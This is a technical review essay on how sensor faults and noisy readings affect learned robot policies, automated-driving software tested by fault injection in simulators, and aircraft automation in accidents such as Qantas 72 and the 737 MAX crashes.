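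*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, by Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google (2018), describes two policies that turn noisy lidar readings directly into a wheeled robot's speed and turning rate. One was trained to reach a point without collisions and the other to follow a path. Their observations could include several recent scans, a simple form of memory. The policies were trained in a 23 by 18 metre area with no moving obstacles, then tested on the plans of three real office buildings, the longest 183 by 66 metres, with up to 40 moving obstacles.

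AutoRL automates the choice of reward and network size, which researchers usually make by hand. It first trains many agents with different weights on parts of the reward, such as progress towards the goal, distance from obstacles and a penalty for collisions, and keeps the weights whose agent completes the task best. It then repeats the search with different network sizes. The resulting policies succeeded 26 per cent more often than the comparison methods at reaching a point and 23 per cent more often at following a path. Chiang and colleagues report that the policies were robust to noise in the lidar, the motors and the robot's estimate of its own position. They also observed a real robot reliably avoiding obstacles in changing surroundings and making trips of more than 80 metres without a collision.

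This result seems to conflict with the cart-poles that learned almost nothing from noisy readings. The many beams and repeated scans explain part of the difference, and the search itself may explain another part. Bordne and Biedenkapp kept SAC's default settings almost unchanged and reported both failed and successful runs. AutoRL discards the agents that learn badly and keeps the best one, so it can still produce an excellent final policy even if noise ruins half of the training runs. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it gives little evidence of how often training with noisy lidar fails.

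How well an agent tolerates noisy readings also depends on the algorithm and the task, even when the agent was trained without noise. Botteghi and colleagues tested TD3, which learns a single fixed action for each observation and uses the lower of two critics' predictions. It kept its performance up to 20 per cent measurement noise when it controlled the wave, but began to fail at 5 per cent when it steered the particle.

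How much error a robot can tolerate depends on the layout of obstacles. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted a hazard analysis method to learned policies and applied it to a simulated delivery drone with lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. They split the drone's mission into phases, listed the actions that could be unsafe in each, and searched for conditions that trigger them. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights past a single tree in still air, and in 90 per cent of flights past a cluster of three trees. With one tree and wind, it succeeded in 95 per cent of flights at 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s.

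Wind and trees caused these failures, not the lidar. Senczyszyn and colleagues list sensor noise, a partly blocked field of view and delayed readings among the disturbances to test, along with slow and noisy motors, but they give results only for wind and obstacle layout. The experiment therefore can't be used to compare the effects of sensor faults and outside disturbances. But it does show that a drone with normal sensors, which fails on one flight in ten when an obstacle is slightly wider, has little margin for errors in measured distance.

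The drone tests also show that a flight can count as a success without being safe. All 20 flights past a single tree counted as successes, but in some of them the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum in the operating rules. Those flights would have been near misses if the obstacle had been a person.

The penalty for coming too close uses the distance that the drone's own lidar measures:

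penalty = −5 × (0.25 − *d*) / 0.25

where *d* is the measured distance in metres and the penalty applies below 0.25. With an accurate lidar, a pass at 0.10 metres costs 3 points. If the lidar reads 0.30 metres too far, the same pass appears to be at 0.40 metres and costs nothing. The fault that causes the close pass also erases it from the score. Anyone who adds lidar faults to such a test needs to measure separation from the simulator's true positions, or the most dangerous faults may look harmless.

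Success rates for ground robots also don't separate collisions from other failures. A robot that fails to reach its goal in an office may have hit someone or stopped in front of a doorway and stayed there. Noise that makes a robot detect obstacles everywhere can lower its success rate without causing any collision.

People are almost entirely absent from these experiments. The cart-pole, wave and swimming-particle tasks include none. The drone's analysis lists death or injury first among the losses to prevent, but the only obstacles in its test flights were trees. The simulated offices come closest to including pedestrians, with 40 moving circles. Real people may step aside for a robot that comes too close, which would prevent some collisions, or stop suddenly in front of it because they expect it to have noticed them.

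## Faults injected into complete driving systems

Most of the agents in those experiments used a single policy to turn readings into actions, but a self-driving car uses several programs. One detects objects in the sensor readings, another tracks them from frame to frame, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path that a controller turns into steering and braking. Each stage can correct a wrong reading or make its effect worse. Researchers inject faults into the whole system while it drives, nearly always in a simulator, to find out which happens.

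### How a campaign runs

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos et al., 2025) describes a small campaign that shows each step. It connected CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to Autoware, an open-source driving system. CARLA produces the sensor data, Autoware returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulated van moves accordingly. A fault injector on the link between the two programs alters the data before it reaches Autoware.

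For each run, a file specifies which sensor fails, how it fails, where on the route the fault begins and how long it lasts. Matos and colleagues injected faults into the lidar, the satellite positioning receiver and three outputs of the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses the van's own motion. The three outputs were turning rate from a gyroscope, acceleration from an accelerometer, and orientation. Each of the five either stopped sending data or became very noisy at one of five points on a city route, and stayed faulty until the end of the run. One of the points was a crossing where a pedestrian steps into the road.

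Testers first make "golden runs" with working sensors, because they can't attribute a crash to a fault if the system also crashes without it. Autoware completed all 25 golden runs, which included normal sensor noise. The test program then ran the 50 combinations of fault and place, resetting the simulator each time. Matos and colleagues repeated the runs with a noisy gyroscope 25 times because the outcomes varied.

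| Fault | Runs | Route completed | Time ran out | Left lane or route | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar silent | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lidar very noisy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gyroscope silent | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gyroscope very noisy | 30 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Satellite positioning, acceleration or orientation, silent or very noisy | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The van stopped and did not move again when its lidar was very noisy, with points off by 2 to 10 per cent of their distance. When the lidar sent no data, the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. The camera did not work in this version of Autoware, so the van had no other sensor for detecting people. Missing lidar data is among the easiest faults to notice, and a time limit on old data, like the one in Nav2, would have detected it.

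With the gyroscope, by contrast, wrong readings were worse than missing ones. Autoware locates the van mainly by matching lidar scans to a map, and a filter combines the result with data from the other sensors. When the gyroscope stopped sending data, the filter worked without it. But when it sent wrong turning rates, the filter used them, and the van had the wrong heading between lidar matches. Whether losing a reading was harmless or disastrous depended on whether another sensor measured the same quantity.

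The good results with satellite positioning faults may not hold on other routes. Matos and colleagues point out that the lidar had plenty of buildings to match on this route, and that satellite data could matter more on an open highway. The injector, as they describe it, silences the whole IMU at once, so the 15 silent runs for the IMU's three outputs may have repeated the same fault.

### A tilted lidar, from detection to braking

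An invented example shows how a fault can pass from one stage to the next. A bump has turned a car's lidar sideways by 2 degrees. The car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a person standing in the middle of its lane. Like the delivery vehicle, it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 4 + 40 = 44 m to stop.

The detector still finds the person because the point cloud is as sharp as ever, but it places them too far to one side by 3.5 per cent of their distance, or 1.7 m at a range of 50 m. The tracker smooths out random scatter but keeps this offset because it is consistent from frame to frame. The offset also shrinks as the car approaches, so the tracker estimates that a person standing still is moving towards the middle of the lane at 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 m/s.

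This second error can cancel the first. If the prediction stage extends the false movement, it correctly predicts that the person will be in the middle of the lane when the car arrives, and the car brakes in time. If the software instead treats such a slow object as stationary, the planner uses only the false position. Suppose it brakes for anything within 1.15 m of the centre of its path, which is half the width of the car plus half the width of a person. The person appears to be that close to the path only once the car is 33 m away, and the car hits them at 10.5 m/s. If the car were travelling at 10 m/s, it would need only 12 m to stop and would not hit the person, even with the same tilt.

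*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes tests of a similar chain in CARLA, with a lidar detector, a tracker, a predictor and adaptive cruise control. An attacker altered the data that another vehicle shared with the car, shifting the reported positions of objects by no more than half a metre. A stopped vehicle that jutted slightly into the lane then appeared to be outside it. In four of ten cases the car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case it was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. Because the attacker chose harmful errors, four in ten is not an estimate of how often accidental misalignment would delay braking. But the tests do show that a half-metre error can persist through every stage when the obstacle is at the edge of the lane.

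### AVFI and its measures

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *AVFI*, presented an early tool for testing a whole driving system in CARLA. It can alter sensor data, corrupt hardware (for example by flipping bits in a command), delay or drop messages, and add noise to the weights of a neural network. It reports four main measures:

- Mission success rate is the percentage of drives that reach their destination in a fixed time.
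- Traffic violations per kilometre counts lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions.
- Accidents per kilometre counts only the collisions.
- Time to traffic violation runs from the injection of the fault to the violation it causes. A longer time gives the system more opportunity to notice the fault and recover.

No single measure is enough to assess the effect of a fault. A car that stops permanently commits no further violations, but its mission success rate falls. Violations per kilometre counts a wheel crossing a lane marking the same as the death of a pedestrian.

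Jha and colleagues tested a neural network that drove using one front camera. Sensor faults made its success rate and its violations per kilometre more variable, and delays between the network's output and the car's controls increased violations significantly. At 15 frames a second, a delay of 30 frames is 2 seconds. They gave no results for faults in the network's weights, so their experiment can't show whether a faulty camera or a damaged network is more dangerous.

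### DriveFI and the moments when a fault matters

Most faults that strike at random cause no hazard. The same research group, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, built a second tool, DriveFI, and tested it on two industrial driving systems, DriveAV from NVIDIA and Apollo from the Chinese company Baidu. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards.

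The systems absorbed these faults in several ways. New sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second and replaced the bad values. Sensor fusion, which combines the detections of several sensors, made up for an error in one of them. Tracking kept a record of an object when it was not detected in a frame, and the controller smoothed out sudden commands. The car could also recover after a fault had affected its driving. In one DriveAV run, 30 consecutive wrong throttle commands made the car speed up, and later braking cancelled the effect. But in an Apollo run, 30 wrong throttle commands came at a worse moment and left too little time to stop.

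DriveFI looks for such moments. It calculates a "safety potential" δ for every frame:

δ = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

The second distance is based on the hardest braking that is still comfortable. In one example, a car travels at 33.5 m/s with a δ of 20 m until another vehicle cuts in and reduces δ by 18 m, to 2 m. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, δ falls below zero and the car crashes.

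To find these cases without simulating every fault, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable depends on the others and on its own recent values. The researchers trained it on normal drives and on drives with random faults. For each frame of a normal drive, DriveFI sets one variable to a wrong value, predicts the car's next speed, position and heading, and recalculates δ. If δ was positive before the fault and is zero or less after it, DriveFI selects the fault for full simulation.

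One drive of 2,400 frames, with 41 types of fault, has 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all at 9 minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI searched three Apollo drives in under 4 hours and selected 561 faults to simulate. The simulations took about 54 hours, and 460 of the faults caused a hazard. Those 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 frames in the three drives, typically when the car first added a pedestrian to its model of its surroundings or when it began to brake.

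"Hazard" here includes any approach to within 1 m of an obstacle, and the median closest distance with the selected faults was 0.32 m. Some of the events that Jha and colleagues call accidents may therefore have been very near misses.

Comparing 561 faults with none also overstates the search's advantage, because the random faults were of other kinds. At least 2,400 of them flipped bits in the graphics processor running DriveAV, while the search altered variables in Apollo. A fairer comparison would draw faults at random from the search's own list of 295,200. If the search found every dangerous one, about one draw in 640 would cause a hazard, and finding each hazard would take four days of simulation. Even that rate would not show how often faults cause hazards on real roads, where they don't occur equally often in all variables and at all moments.

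The search most often selected faults in the throttle command (24 per cent), the input to the controller (18 per cent) and the obstacle type determined by sensor fusion (15 per cent). It never selected faults in the obstacle type determined by the camera alone. An error in one sensor's output was evidently less dangerous than the same error after fusion. But each fault lasted for a single frame, so this may not hold for lasting faults such as mud on a lidar window.

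The results also depend on the software. When the researchers deleted obstacles over many frames, DriveAV performed better than Apollo, partly because it has a separate neural network that detects free road. A software update that added or removed such a network could change the results, so tests of one version are weak evidence about the next.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) extends this kind of search to faults in the weights of the neural network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on the market. One procedure looks for the bits that do the most damage when flipped, and another looks for the most dangerous time to flip them.

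### Twenty-four sensor faults in Apollo

DriveFI mostly corrupts values inside the software. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Tian, Ding and colleagues, presents FADE, a tool that imitates damage to the sensors. FADE has 16 models of camera faults and eight of lidar faults, each with adjustable parameters. The parameters for rain on the lens include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks. Those for a knocked lidar are the angles by which the point cloud rotates.

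FADE runs 100 traffic scenarios with and without each fault. For each fault, it starts with four random versions and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the most successful ones. A version scores well if it shortens the time to a collision or moves the car further from the path it takes with working sensors. The search ends when the best four versions stay the same for three generations. A violation counts only if none occurs when Apollo drives the same scenario without the fault.

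The table gives averages over ten repeats. Each figure appears to be the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which more than five versions of the fault caused a violation.

| Lidar fault | Scenarios | Camera fault | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar rotated | 95.0 | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar shifted | 90.6 | Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
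| Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 | Lens partly covered | 25.8 |
| Crosstalk from other lidars | 78.6 | Blur | 25.0 |
| Strong light | 65.7 | Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 |
| Lost beams | 60.8 | Snow on the lens | 22.6 |
| Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |

Of the other eight camera faults, a colour shift caused violations in 9.4 scenarios, and the rest caused them in fewer than three each. A reddish tint made Apollo stop at green traffic lights, and a yellowish tint made it treat yellow lights as green and drive through.

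Tian and colleagues count collisions as violations, but also blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. They do not separate these in their counts, so the 95 violations are not necessarily all crashes. They leave the severity of the violations to later work. By their rules, all five of Autoware's safe stops with a noisy lidar would have counted as violations.

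Lidar faults nevertheless caused far more problems than camera faults. Rotating the camera led to violations in 0.6 scenarios, while rotating the lidar led to violations in 95. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes the positions of objects mainly from the lidar and uses the camera more for identifying them. Fusion can therefore use the lidar to correct for a misplaced camera, but it can't use the camera to correct for a misplaced lidar.

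The counts also depend on how severe each simulated fault can become. Rain on both the lens and the lidar caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, fewer than half as many as rain, snow or mud on the lidar alone. A wet camera is unlikely to make the car safer, so the lidar-only fault was probably more severe. Tian and colleagues suggest that lost beams did less harm because the system can adapt as a lidar ages, but short simulated drives can't test that explanation.

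They then compared FADE with generic image and point-cloud corruptions from an existing benchmark, using the same scenarios and search. For several faults, FADE found many more violations.

| Generic corruption | Scenarios | Fault in FADE | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sensors | 52.5 | Rotated and shifted sensors | 95.9 |
| Impulse noise in the point cloud | 60.5 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
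| Gaussian noise in the point cloud | 41.1 | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |
| Brighter image | 9.6 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Fog | 0.3 | Mist | 0.2 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that FADE is better at discovering violations, which is true in these tests. This doesn't mean its faults are more realistic, since rotating the lidar further would also cause more violations. Checking their realism would require comparing FADE's models with data from damaged sensors. The models also don't cover radar, a gap in earlier injection tools that Possenti and colleagues set out to fill.

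The researchers partly addressed the objection by recreating dangerous cases from the simulator on a real car running Apollo 6.0, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They stuck paper over the camera lens, scattered confetti on it, moved or turned the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For each fault they ran five rounds of ten cases. On average, the violation happened again in 60 per cent of cases with a covered lens, 62 per cent with confetti, 80 per cent with a shifted lidar, 82 per cent with a rotated one and 92 per cent with strong light.

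Tian and colleagues call these figures failure rates, but they apply only to cases that had already gone wrong in simulation, so they don't give the chance that a car with a tilted lidar will fail on an ordinary drive. The researchers also adjusted the paper, confetti and lidar to match the simulated faults. The test is good evidence that Apollo's reaction carries over from simulator to road, but weaker evidence that real dirt and damage look like the simulated faults.

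### Wrong objects instead of wrong readings

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information about surrounding vehicles just before it reached the planner, rather than imitating sensors. A car missing from that information has the same effect whether mud, fog or a detector error removed it.

In the simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars have priority. A simple controller looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. Of the 18,356 valid runs, 8,695 had no injected errors. The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without.

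| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.20 times |
| All cars in a blind region missing | 4.92 times |
| All positions rotated | 2.52 times |
| A car that isn't there | 2.23 times |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| All distances wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

About one run in 100 ended in a collision without injected errors, compared with roughly five or six in 100 when the injected error was a missing car. This fits the earlier braking example, where never starting to brake led to the worst outcome.

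Much of the detail is specific to this junction, and a different road layout could produce a different ranking. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the queue multiplied the odds by six, but doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

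The odds also understate the danger of an error that does occur. For lasting errors, the program activated the error at the start of each run with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. On average, 18.2 per cent of these runs contained an error, but the results also count the runs without one. Allowing for this, roughly one lasting error in five or six led to a collision.

The same arithmetic makes a second result doubtful. Nascimento and colleagues report that lasting errors reduced the average closest distance between the cars by 1.73 m, from 8.62 m. But even if the cars had touched in every run with an active error, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 m. Something else must have differed when the injector was on, perhaps the timing of the software. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision were no higher than normal when the probability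 of an error was 1 or 5 per cent.

### End-to-end models and real hardware

All the industrial systems above divide driving into stages. An end-to-end model instead uses one trained network, or several trained together, to turn images into a path or steering commands. It may have no separate tracker or fusion stage to compensate for a bad frame.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests five end-to-end driving models on ten routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, with severe random noise in the camera images. Letting each model adjust itself to the noisy images during the drive improved the driving score of all five. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because where the researchers tried several settings, they reported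 the one with the best adapted score.

According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), Bench2Drive cannot realistically represent response delays because its simulator runs in step with the driving model. The simulated traffic effectively pauses while the model computes. A fault that slows the software would therefore look harmless in Bench2Drive, although delays were among the most damaging faults in AVFI.

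*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) avoids this problem with a test bench. A workstation simulates the road and sends camera images to an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles, which has to respond in real time. The study compared a system with separate stages to PilotNet, a simple end-to-end network that steers using a front camera. The table shows how often the car still completed its task when some images arrived too late to use.

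| System and task | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Separate stages, sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Separate stages, overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| PilotNet, following a lane | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

The cameras ran at ten frames a second, so a loss of 10 per cent means about one missing image every second. That was enough to make nearly half of the overtaking manoeuvres fail, even though the system had separate stages. The task mattered much more than the design, since the two systems differed by about four percentage points on the sharp turn, the only task both attempted. PilotNet is a basic lane-keeping network, so its results may not apply to the larger end-to-end models on Bench2Drive. Failed tasks also include some without a collision,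 such as when a car gives up overtaking and stays behind the lorry.

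## Accidents and field records

Accident investigators start with the harm and work back to the faulty reading, using flight recorders, recovered parts and reconstructions, whereas researchers using a simulator choose the fault and when it begins. The most complete public accounts come from airliners, whose automatic controls followed fixed rules written by engineers, not policies learned by trial and error. The danger arises in the same way, because each rule turned a reading into an action that would have been reasonable if the reading had been true. A learned policy might respond more or less strongly to the same false reading, so these cases don't show how a neural network would behave. But fixed rules are easier to investigate, because an engineer can look up the exact threshold that a false reading crossed.

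### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Of the 135 people on board, nine died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the start of the accident to a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal.

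The aircraft had two of these altimeters. During the approach, the left one repeatedly gave a height of −8 feet. This had to be wrong, because even on the ground a correct reading is between −2 and −6 feet. But −8 was within the range the altimeter could report, and its computer labelled it "normal", meaning other systems could use it.

One of those systems was the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. It took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one signalled a fault. Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which cuts the engines to idle. It enters this mode only when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The false height met the first condition. At 2,000 feet, the pilots selected a steady rate of descent,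 which met the last condition, and the engines went to idle.

The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and was still flying the approach while the other automatic system was landing the aircraft. As the speed dropped, the autopilot raised the nose further and further to stay on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway.

| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
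|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The pilots select a descent, and the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The pilots extend the flaps for landing |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed starts to fall below the selected value |
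| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | – | The throttles go fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | – | The flight recorder stops |

The pilots had several clues. The captain's display showed −8 feet, a landing-gear warning sounded repeatedly while the aircraft was still high, and both main displays showed the word "RETARD". One pilot remarked that a radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed. But their manuals did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect the other automatic systems, and the pilots did not fully understand the automation that depended on it. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) treats the accident as an "automation surprise" and discusses "buggy mental models".

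For about a minute, the effect of the fault also looked normal. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up so close to the runway that it had to reach the glide path from above, which meant losing both speed and height. The pilots therefore expected the engines to be at idle. As in the braking example with the biased lidar, observations matched predictions while the danger grew.

The pilots had 24 seconds between the speed falling below the selected value and the stall warning, and they spent them on the landing checklist. The airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or abandon the landing. When the warning came, the first officer immediately pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Nobody pushed them fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began, and the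 engines took almost four more seconds to reach full thrust. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the aircraft would have continued to fly normally if the crew had carried out the standard recovery correctly and at once.

The false height reading started the accident but did not make it inevitable. The same aircraft had entered the same mode by mistake on each of the previous two days, and both crews had switched off the automation and continued safely. The Board also listed as contributing factors the short line-up, the captain's additional role as instructor on this flight, and the lack of any requirement for experienced pilots to practise stall recovery. In 2004, Boeing had reviewed two similar incidents and concluded that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warnings to intervene in time. Software that compared the two altimeters went into new aircraft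 from 2006, but about 1,200 older ones, including this one, could not use it.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth suddenly dived while cruising at 37,000 feet. Unlike the 737's autothrottle, its flight computers compared readings from several sensors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), explains how a false reading got through the comparison.

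The reading was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerously high value. Three units supplied the angle. Two minutes before the dive, one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. Many of the spikes probably occurred because the unit attached one quantity's label to another quantity's value.

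The computers normally used the average of the first two units' angles. If either angle differed too much from the median of all three, they ignored both and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's angle remained wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. These rules dealt well with a lasting error, a drift or a single spike.

The weakness came at the end of the 1.2 seconds. For one sample, the computers accepted the new average without checking it against the third unit or limiting how fast it could change. On flight 72, a second spike was present at exactly that moment. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers used

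(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

This triggered two automatic protections at once. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the computers did not respond for about 1.8 seconds.

The dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and people without belts were injured more often and more severely. The aircraft dived again within three minutes, less steeply. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first false readings.

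The captain had recognized the false data before the dive. His speed and height displays were fluctuating, and stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding although the aircraft wasn't close to either condition. He switched to the standby instruments and his colleague's display. But none of the warnings indicated a problem with the flight controls, and the computers kept using the faulty unit. A person who correctly diagnoses a sensor fault can't prevent the harm if the automation keeps using the sensor and briefly overrides the controls.

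Timing explains why such short spikes injured 119 people, even though Glossop and colleagues' simulated cart-poles easily survived two false readings in a row. A spike that arrived a little earlier or later would have had no effect. Timing also mattered in the searches for dangerous moments in driving software.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. Airbus fed the recorded elevator movements into a simulator and reproduced the first dive without adding turbulence. It then showed that the captain's inputs could not have caused those movements, but that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have, if the second lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the waiting period. The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

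Investigators did not determine what caused the unit to produce spikes. They considered software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and radio interference, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell. The unit's built-in tests were not designed to detect this kind of error, and the reviews and simulations during the A330's development had not revealed the weakness in the flight computers. Airbus redesigned the calculation after the accident.

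### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Persistent errors in angle-of-attack readings contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, Albright (2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing used MCAS to counter this without a new type certificate or extra pilot training. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When that sensor falsely reported that the nose was too high, the software moved the horizontal tail to lower it.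 The pilots could trim the tail back, but the false reading persisted, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The A330's computers rejected a unit whose angle-of-attack reading was wrong for more than a second, so they handled lasting errors easily. Such errors were the worst case for MCAS, because each time the pilots returned the aircraft to a normal attitude, the software again classified that attitude as dangerous.

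The Indonesian investigators' 322-page report on the Lion Air crash lists 89 findings and no single cause (summarized in Bellamy, 2019). The findings include a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor, a lack of pilot reporting and training, design flaws in MCAS, and poor oversight of its certification.

The cause of the false reading on the Ethiopian flight is disputed. Ethiopia's final report, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS "due to erroneous AOA [angle of attack] input". The US National Transportation Safety Board agrees that the sensor's output was wrong but says that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow. It complains that the Ethiopian report left out the board's evidence for this.

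How the sensor failed matters for maintenance and manufacturing, but much less for the software, which received a falsely high angle in both crashes. A misaligned sensor still follows the airflow with an offset, whereas a sensor without its vane no longer measures the airflow. Software that relies on one such sensor cannot safely correct for either fault.

### Driver assistance in glare and dust

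Road crashes rarely have public records this detailed. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns a closely related problem but has not yet established a chain of causes for each crash. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and must be ready to take over. It detects the road ahead with cameras alone.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. An upgrade means that the regulator wants a closer look, but it doesn't mean that a defect has been found. NHTSA (2026) estimates in its opening document that the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The regulator was still collecting evidence when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July.

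NHTSA lists nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), one of them fatal. It is concerned that glare or airborne material such as dust can degrade the cameras' performance without FSD detecting the problem or warning the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. From Tesla's answers, NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

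A working camera that faces the sun has what ISO calls a performance insufficiency, not a fault. But the investigation is mainly about the software that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. FSD relies on a driver to take over, as Boeing had relied on pilots to recover from a false height reading, and a driver can do this only with enough warning.

Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed its detection software for the change. It started work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA has not published a test of whether radar would have prevented the other six.

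### Stopping in traffic and pulling over

A car that stops for an obstacle that isn't there protects nobody and becomes an obstacle itself. Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a stationary car ahead, the driver needs

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 45 + 75 = 120 m

At motorway speed, a driver who looks away for two more seconds needs another 60 m to stop. "Stop if in doubt" is therefore a much safer rule for a warehouse cart than for a car on a motorway.

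In two fatal crashes that became public in September 2026, a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. The reason for the stop was redacted in both cases. A falsely detected obstacle could explain such a stop, but so could a software error, a real object or something the driver did, so neither crash counts as evidence of a sensor fault without the redacted information.

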